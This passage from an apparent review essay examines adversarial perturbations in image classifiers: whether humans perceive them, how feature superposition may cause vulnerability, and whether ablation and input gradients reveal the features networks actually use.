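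Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, which people could notice. The researchers also added a layer to each network that imitated how human vision blurs towards the edge of the visual field. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the object. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures.

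Most people were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

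A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding the details that distinguish a dog from a cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with a limit of 40 levels, and still asked them to choose "cat" or "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups. When the researchers split the answers by speed, this preference was significant only among the faster ones.

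The perturbations therefore pushed people towards a particular class, but participants did not have to say what they saw. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations blurred or sharpened edges, altered textures and changed dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. They describe these as informal observations. The changes were also about six times larger than those in the naming test by Menn and colleagues, so we can infer little from the result about perturbations at the usual limits.

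Some of the rise in errors may occur because the perturbations cover details in the images. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5 per cent with the real perturbations and 8.9 per cent with the flipped ones.

### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, capped at 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and set no time limit. They showed people two copies of the same photograph with different perturbations and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Since both copies showed the same object, people could not answer by identifying it. Someone guessing would pick the copy perturbed toward the named category half the time.

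| Participants | The two copies | Preference above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat made more catlike or less catlike to a network | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | Another object pushed towards "cat", or given the mirror image of that perturbation | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | One copy pushed towards "cat" and one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Cats and trucks represent several classes here. In the first experiment, a perturbation might have made a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might have chosen whichever copy looked more distorted, though a control experiment counted against this. In the third, people saw the same pair and gave different answers depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. This addresses both objections, because the perturbation must have contained information about the class that people could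 see.

The effect was reliable but very small. With perturbations limited to 2 levels, people in the third experiment chose the copy that matched the attack 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3 per cent of the time. After correction for guessing, these figures are 4 and 71 per cent. Across the three experiments, Cohen's d at this limit was between 0.18 and 0.20, and the bias grew with the size of the perturbations.

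In a further experiment, 396 people each compared perturbations made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, both aimed at the same class with a limit of 16 levels. They chose the transformers' copies 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance, with a Cohen's d of 0.91. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, but edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so edges can explain only a small part of the preference.

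In the three main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks at once and made the perturbations withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling. Like averaging, this favours patterns that networks share over those specific to one network. A perturbation made with a single network might influence people less, or not at all.

It is also unclear whether people noticed the changes they were responding to. They could study the two copies side by side for as long as they liked, and nobody asked them whether they could see a difference. Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had a stronger effect, but they estimated conspicuousness with a formula.

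Two papers report tests of whether people notice perturbations. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures had been altered, with changes limited to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which uses perturbations to test models of brain activity, reports a pilot experiment in which its smallest perturbations were below the point where people notice noise. If the same people took both this kind of test and the choice task on the same screen, researchers could check whether the bias remains when someone can't tell the altered picture from the original.

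A bias from unnoticed changes would show that the pattern has some meaning for human vision, but in too weak a sense for anyone to use it to explain the network's answer. The pattern would still not be recognisable, since someone who picks the more catlike copy 52 times out of 100 has not identified whiskers or an ear.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Other recent experiments use whole synthetic pictures instead of small perturbations. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates pictures near the boundary between two classes and tries to steer individual people towards one class. This sometimes worked, and it worked best for pairs such as frog and turtle. Training the models further on people's answers improved their predictions by only a few per cent.

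Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used such pictures to compare people with robust networks. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class, such as "lion", and another put in a different class, such as "race car". They made 1,008 pictures using four robust networks. Sixty people each saw some of the pictures and chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

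Each network matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice between 85.0 and 86.8 per cent of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50 per cent, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them. The informative results are that no network did much better than the others, and that people usually agreed with one another on pictures that split the networks.

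Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by testing 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures are unusually difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. But the gap means that even if Menn and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with a robust network, it would not be a reliable substitute for human judges in the conditions that people never saw.

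## Features that share neurons and interfere with one another

In Menn and colleagues' test, people could name objects in perturbations averaged over 270 networks, but Dujmović and colleagues found that people did no better than chance on images made from single networks. Perhaps a single network's perturbation mixes many patterns, each of which a person could recognise alone. That could happen if a network stores its features in overlapping directions, so that an attacker can change the network's value for one feature by slightly changing many others. A perturbation could then look like noise even if every feature in the network meant something to people.

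### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that in the layer, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Reading the layer along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

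Superposition can make a single unit respond to several unrelated things, but finding such a unit doesn't prove there is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles to one another can also each spread across several units without interfering.

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in toy networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then try to rebuild it:

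h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. One such network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually all active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

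Overlap does little harm when features are rarely active together, because interference is usually small and a negative bias b can filter it out. But an attacker can combine features in ways that almost never occur in ordinary data.

### Five features in two dimensions

Take five directions of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, so the reading of feature 1, before any ReLU, is

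r₁ = x₁ + 0.309x₂ − 0.809x₃ − 0.809x₄ + 0.309x₅

Suppose an attacker may change the five inputs by a total L2 size of 0.1. Without overlap, the attacker would spend all of it on x₁ and raise the reading by 0.1. With overlap, the best choice is to change each input in proportion to its coefficient:

| Feature | Coefficient | Change to the input | Effect on r₁ | Share of the perturbation's squared size |
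|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.063 | +0.063 | 40% |
| 2 and 5, each | 0.309 | +0.020 | +0.006 | 3.8% |
| 3 and 4, each | −0.809 | −0.051 | +0.041 | 26.2% |

The squared coefficients add up to 2.5, so the reading rises by 0.1 × √2.5, or 0.158. That is 1.58 times what the attacker could achieve without overlap, and 60 per cent of the perturbation's squared size falls on the other four features.

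If the features were whiskers, wheels, feathers, windows and leaves, all patterns anyone could name, the enlarged perturbation would show faint whiskers mixed with traces of leaves and wheels and negatives of feathers and windows. With five features, someone might still pick out the whiskers. But if n features are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squared coefficients add up to n/m. At 100 features per dimension, the attacker gains a factor of 10, but most people would see only noise because just 1 per cent of the squared size falls on the target.

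The reading resembles one of Goh's mixed linear features, except that the parts added to the useful one are also meaningful. The filter matters because these parts disturb the reading even on ordinary pictures. If b is −0.35, one neighbouring feature at full strength adds 0.309, so the output stays at zero. Both neighbours together add 0.618, so the output is 0.268 even though feature 1 is absent. Ordinary pictures would rarely contain both neighbours, but an attacker can add them.

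### Changing the overlap in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations one tenth the size of an average input. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in real networks.

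Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and proposed that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active, from always to a tenth of the time. Networks with more features per dimension were again more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Varying how often features are active changes the test data as well as the superposition, but they argue that this should have weakened the trend.

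Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in the other direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust networks often withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

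In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement directly. In their artificial task, each input contains separate pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one whose evidence has the largest sum. The network must pass this evidence through m dimensions. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could recompute the correct class after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

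In a linear network, the L2 perturbation that most favours class t over class s is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations from projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, while random directions scored about zero. But the formula is simply the slope that the attack follows, so the two would match even without any overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

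The experiments that changed the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 per cent. Part of these drops may come from the extra classes, since each one adds another wrong answer the network can give.

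The arrangement also affected whether attacks transferred between networks trained from different starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When evidence for different classes tended to appear together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 per cent transferred. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

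### Looking for the same effect in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues controlled overlap in a real classifier by inserting a narrow layer just before a vision transformer's output. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the picture towards each class. They compared this with how much that class's direction overlapped with the direction of the attack, leaving out the original and new classes. In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship".

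The results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 2 levels out of 255, were:

| Width of the inserted layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual push | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

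The correlation is high in the narrowest layer partly because that layer has a width of two. All ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so pushing towards one class has to move the others too. The pattern also appeared without an inserted layer, when a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer of its 384 dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

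The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the toy networks, where removing the overlap removed the successful attacks. Here, widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably take this small gain as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But it also suggests that overlap between the classes in the last layer was not the main weakness of the wider networks. The main weakness could still have been overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

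The features in this experiment are whole classes, so they have names from the start. Studying the features in earlier layers requires a way to find them. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, the activations a become a list z and then a reconstruction a′:

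z = ReLU(W_enc a + b),  a′ = W_dec z

Training lowers ‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most zᵢ at or near zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction that may correspond to one of the network's features, and researchers usually name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. When limited to the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition, since more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct. But a robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they carry less detail about the image. Gorton and Lewis accept that their measure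 is indirect, and that nobody can yet change the superposition in a real network to test the effect on its robustness.

Bereska and colleagues got a mixed result with a different measure. They used each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation to calculate an effective number of features, in which weak or rarely active features count for less. After adversarial training, this number as much as doubled in two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 per cent in ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. The deeper layers of a full-width ResNet-18 gained many features on CIFAR-10.

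A network can therefore become more robust while representing more features, which Bereska and colleagues say contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The contradiction is only partial, because a network with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to the old ones, so more features don't necessarily mean more overlap. Shi and colleagues review these studies and say it's unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether it is necessary for their vulnerability.

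### What adversarial training drops

A single-author preprint from August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests why adversarial training might reduce superposition. It uses the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but defines 30 features as robust and 70 as non-robust in advance. Robust features have values up to 6.0, and non-robust features have values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, while standard training dropped no features at the two highest levels.

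The match is perfect, but the amplitudes almost guarantee it. The attacks had a size of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, one tenth that of an average input. An attacker could therefore shift any single non-robust feature by several times its maximum value, while a robust feature at full strength would keep most of its value. Dropping a non-robust feature also adds little to the loss, because the loss uses squared errors and a feature 30 times fainter contributes 1/900 as much.

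None of the 100 features looks like anything, so the experiment can't distinguish features people would recognise from those they wouldn't. Faint whiskers and faint camera grain would both count as non-robust, and the network would drop both. The toy network also rebuilds its input rather than classifying it.

The preprint's account also changes how one might read the experiments of Gorton and Lewis, who found that adversarial training reduces superposition and took this as support for the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable. In the preprint's account, the network drops features that are fragile whether or not they overlap, and superposition falls because fewer features remain. Less superposition after adversarial training would then fit the 2019 view of non-robust features equally well.

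### Fragile patterns in the data, overlap in the network

Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to the data, which implies that any network relying on a fragile pattern will be vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how the network represents a feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. If so, giving a network more dimensions for the same features should make it more robust, though patterns that are fragile in the data would stay fragile.

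Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why networks learn from relabelled perturbations, because these would contain combinations of useful features. To see how this could work in the pentagon, suppose a new classifier scores each class by how well a picture matches the average of the training perturbations with that label. A picture containing only feature 3 scores 1 for class 3 and at most 0.309 for any other class, so the classifier labels it correctly even though most of each perturbation consisted of other features.

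The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain this way. If all five features were robust, each picture would still clearly show its original class despite its new label. A network trained on such pictures would learn the wrong classes, as with leakage, but the network of Ilyas and colleagues mostly did not. So overlap between robust features is probably not enough, and the perturbations must also have changed some patterns by a large part of their natural range.

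Stevinson and colleagues could test this in their artificial task, where they control the overlap. They could perturb inputs using a network with too few dimensions, relabel those inputs with fixed targets, and train a network with enough dimensions on them. If the new network learned the true classes, overlap alone could produce the 2019 result.

Both accounts can be true of the same network. Suppose the direction for camera grain overlaps with the direction for whiskers. Because the grain is faint, an attacker can add it with only a small change to the image, and adding it also increases the network's activation along the whisker direction. The network's answer then changes because of the whisker feature, which anyone could name, even though the added grain means nothing to a person.

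Overlap might also explain why averaging perturbations helped participants in Menn and colleagues' study understand them. If networks arrange their features differently, each perturbation contains different unrelated patterns, which averaging would cancel, leaving the target. However, Stevinson and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Some unrelated patterns would then survive averaging, at least among networks of the same design.

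### Whether autoencoder features keep their meaning under attack

If attacks work through interference, a sparse autoencoder feature that people named "whiskers" might become active on a perturbed photograph of a truck. The name would then describe what activates the feature in ordinary photographs but not in perturbed ones.

Gorton and Lewis recently measured how autoencoder features respond to attacks by counting the active features in ResNet18 for 100,000 pictures in each condition. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. In earlier layers, projected gradient descent raised the count by 12 to 39 per cent.

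Gorton and Lewis had predicted this increase in active features, because each overlapping feature gives an attacker another way to reach the target. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may use more features to describe unfamiliar ones, even if the attack didn't work through interference. Counting active features also doesn't show whether the named objects or textures were in the pictures.

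In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues examined a version of CLIP, using autoencoders that turn 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. They first checked that the autoencoders preserved the attack. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the network continue:

| Pictures | No autoencoder | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
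|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The figures are accuracies on pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Most attacks still worked after the reconstruction, so the autoencoder features contain enough of the perturbation to mislead the network. The researchers also compared which features were active before and after the attack, but they present this comparison as exploratory, and it doesn't test whether people's names for the features still fit.

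The autoencoder may also add its own fragility. This one has 64 features per dimension, so if their directions were evenly spread, overlap would make the best attack on one of its readings 8 times as strong. A feature might therefore switch on because the autoencoder's directions overlap, even if the network itself distinguishes the two patterns.

In a direct test, people would first name autoencoder features from ordinary photographs. For each feature, researchers would then perturb other photographs that don't contain the named thing, within a stated limit, to switch the feature on. New raters, who don't know which feature the attack targeted, would look for the named thing in the perturbed photograph and in the enlarged perturbation. Researchers would also add random noise of the same size to measure how easily the feature switches on without an attack.

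The test would also need autoencoders with almost random directions for comparison. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which such autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If the names for the almost random autoencoders' features were just as stable under attack, a stable name would not be evidence that an autoencoder had found one of the network's own features.

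## Whether a recognisable feature is one the network uses

Suppose the name people give a feature stays accurate even when someone attacks the picture. The network's answer might still not depend on that feature. Claims that recognisable content explains a network often pass over this possibility by reasoning in three steps, which together make up the argument from perceptibility:

1. People can name what excites a unit, such as beds.
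2. The unit therefore represents beds.
3. The network therefore uses beds to decide what a picture shows.

### From a name to a cause

The best case for the argument is that training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, and very few of the patterns a unit could respond to have a name. A unit that responds to beds in many different rooms therefore probably didn't arise by accident, and it is reasonable to guess that training produced it because it helped lower the loss. Interventions have also confirmed some of the names people give to units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a study of image-generating networks in which changing certain groups of units controlled whether windows or people appeared in the pictures.

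The name people give a unit can misdescribe what it represents, even if nobody has tampered with the network to falsify its visualisations. Leavitt and Morcos retell Huszár's example of a unit that responds to pictures of static. If the static's 3,072 pixel values are drawn independently from a bell curve, the most probable picture is plain grey, but samples almost always lie about 55 standard deviations (the square root of 3,072) away from it. A search for the picture that most excites the unit may therefore end at a grey square, which looks nothing like the static that excites it in practice.

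A network can also represent a concept without using it. In the earlier example, a whisker unit with a weight of zero looks exactly like one with a large weight. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the unit and watch the output.

### Silencing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units devoted to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

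selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that is active only for buses scores 1.

They then set units to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the loss on test pictures rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others.

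This counts against the idea that a network depends most on units devoted to one class, but class selectivity is not the same as recognisability. A unit that responds to stripes is easy to name but has low class selectivity, because zebras, tigers and deckchairs all have stripes. If a unit responded to the camera grain in cat pictures, its selectivity would be high, but nobody could name it. Morcos and colleagues say their results may not extend to units selective for a feature rather than a class.

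They also found that networks which do better on new pictures depend less on single units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five best withstood the removal of channels better than the five worst. Silencing a nameable unit may therefore have little effect because the network spreads its evidence across many units, not because the concept is irrelevant.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that silencing a unit can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They silenced units in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks, some trained on ImageNet and others on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene. Silencing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage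 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally large classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also erased random directions in the same layer's activations. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than silencing a single unit did. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half the units, when silenced one at a time, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

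Their best evidence for the argument from perceptibility is a prediction test. For each unit, they measured how closely the regions that activated it overlapped with regions people had labelled with any of 1,198 visual concepts. They trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict, from these overlaps, the class on which the network's performance would fall most without the unit. On units from two other networks, the classifier was right 38.67 per cent of the time, compared with 0.27 per cent for random guessing among the 365 classes. Nameable content is therefore a real clue to what a unit does for the network, but far from a complete one, since the prediction failed for most units and class selectivity predicted the most affected class almost as well (38.08 per cent).

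A network can also use a concept without keeping it in one unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet while randomly switching off half the channels of the last convolutional layer in each round of training. Far fewer of that layer's units then matched a labelled concept, and silencing any single unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. Overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. A researcher looking for a bed unit in this network might not have found one, even though the network could still recognise bedrooms.

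*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. Several units could carry the same feature, so silencing one can understate how much the network relies on that feature.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed that kind of unit in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. They added the average class selectivity of the units to the loss:

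loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks at each setting of α and left the output layer out of the average, because that layer has to be selective to work.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. Penalising selectivity with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, reducing a ResNet20's selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered its accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity did far more harm. With α = 5, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25 per cent.

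The penalty might only have shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew.

These networks show that image classifiers can work without much class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The bed unit is evidence that an already trained network uses one of its units, so the results of Zhou and colleagues and of Leavitt and Morcos are compatible. The penalty acted on selectivity for classes, so the units in the altered networks may have been as easy to name as those in ordinary networks.

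None of these experiments sorted units by how easily a small perturbation can flip them. Silencing a unit also removes everything it responds to at once, which is a problem for mixtures like the invented truck feature. In ordinary pictures, that feature depends mostly on the outline, but an attack changes it mostly through the useless pattern. Silencing it on ordinary pictures would mostly measure how much the network needs the outline. A researcher could correctly conclude that the network uses truck outlines, then wrongly conclude that an attack works by altering them.

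### How a gradient can look like an object without affecting the answer

Researchers also look for recognisable content in a network's input gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on a class score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a short derivation to show that even if the gradient for "cat" looks like a cat, the network may not be deciding by looking at the cat.

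A classifier usually turns its class scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Now add the same function of the picture, g(x), to every score. Each exponential gains the factor exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ) / ( exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) ) = pᵢ

Every probability stays the same for every picture, so no decision changes. But the gradient of each score does change:

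∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Suppose a is a picture of a cat written as a list of pixel weights, and let g(x) = 100 · aᵀx. The gradient of g is 100a for every picture. If 100a is much larger than the original gradients, adding g to every score will make the gradient of each score look like a cat, including the score for "truck". If the original scores for a picture are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", the probabilities are 73.1 and 26.9 per cent both before and after g is added.

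The gradient of the loss is immune to this trick. For class i, it is

∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding g contributes −∇g to the first term and +∇g to the second, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two contributions cancel. Projected gradient descent follows the loss gradient, so adding g doesn't change its attacks, including those that Kim and colleagues directed through sorted units. Adding g also doesn't change the difference between two class scores, so that difference is a better guide than a single score to what separates a cat from a truck.

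Loss gradients can also mislead because a tiny change in the loss can greatly change its slope. Srinivas and Fleuret add a fine ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10.

### What the gradients of trained networks may reflect

The derivation shows only what is possible, since nobody adds a picture of a cat to an ordinary network's scores. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the gradients of trained networks have any recognisable structure. They suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical a picture is of that class. Its gradient would then point towards more typical pictures of the class, even though the network needs only the differences between scores to make a decision.

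To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra term in its loss, known as score-matching, that made the class scores better measures of typicality. Another had a term that made them worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then computed images that maximised each class score and had a separately trained classifier label them:

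| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Computed images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Better measure of typicality | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Worse measure of typicality | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Making the scores worse measures of typicality lowered accuracy by 3 points on photographs, but by 43 points on the computed images. The legibility of a network's images can therefore vary much more than its classification accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the derivation, though, because legibility was measured using another network rather than people, and each kind of training may have changed which features the network used.

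Srinivas and Fleuret also used gradients to choose the least important pixels in a picture, replaced them with the picture's average value, and checked whether the ordinary network still classified the picture correctly. Gradients from the score-matched network and from the one with the gradient penalty identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A recognisable gradient can help locate the object, and so the pixels most networks need, even if it comes from a different network. Its usefulness therefore doesn't prove that it describes the network someone wants to explain.

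### Whether gradients mark the pixels a network needs

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. They ranked the pixels of each picture by gradient size and made two new datasets. One kept a given percentage of pixels from the top of the ranking and the other kept the same percentage from the bottom, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained new networks on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy for bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy for top-ranked pixels. A random ranking would give a difference of zero.

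For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest whenever the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative, and the difference grew with the size of the perturbations used in training. They were more informative for one simpler standard network too, which was trained on house numbers.

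Training new networks measures what a network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The choice of pixels can also reveal the label. If a robust network's largest gradients trace the outline of a frog, the remaining pixels form a frog-shaped patch, and a new network could learn from the shape alone. Shah and colleagues report broadly similar but less consistent results without retraining, which partly addresses both concerns.

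They avoided these problems with an artificial dataset whose informative pixels they knew in advance. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the block with the square changed almost no predictions.

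The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients also highlighted the square. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues conclude that a standard network's gradient for one picture also highlights places where the evidence appears in other pictures. They call this feature leakage. It is unrelated to the robust feature leakage in the 2019 training sets.

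The standard network's gradient correctly shows that a small change in the block with the square would alter the score. But blanking that block showed that the network's answer doesn't depend on what the block currently contains. The argument from perceptibility depends on what would happen if the visible feature were absent, which a gradient doesn't measure because it only gives the effect of a tiny change.

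Maps that look better than plain gradients are not necessarily more reliable. Leavitt and Morcos describe tests in which many methods for highlighting important pixels gave almost the same map after researchers reset the network's weights to random values. Some resembled the output of a simple edge detector. According to Shah and colleagues, plain input gradients pass tests of this kind, while several methods designed to make them less noisy fail.

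### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

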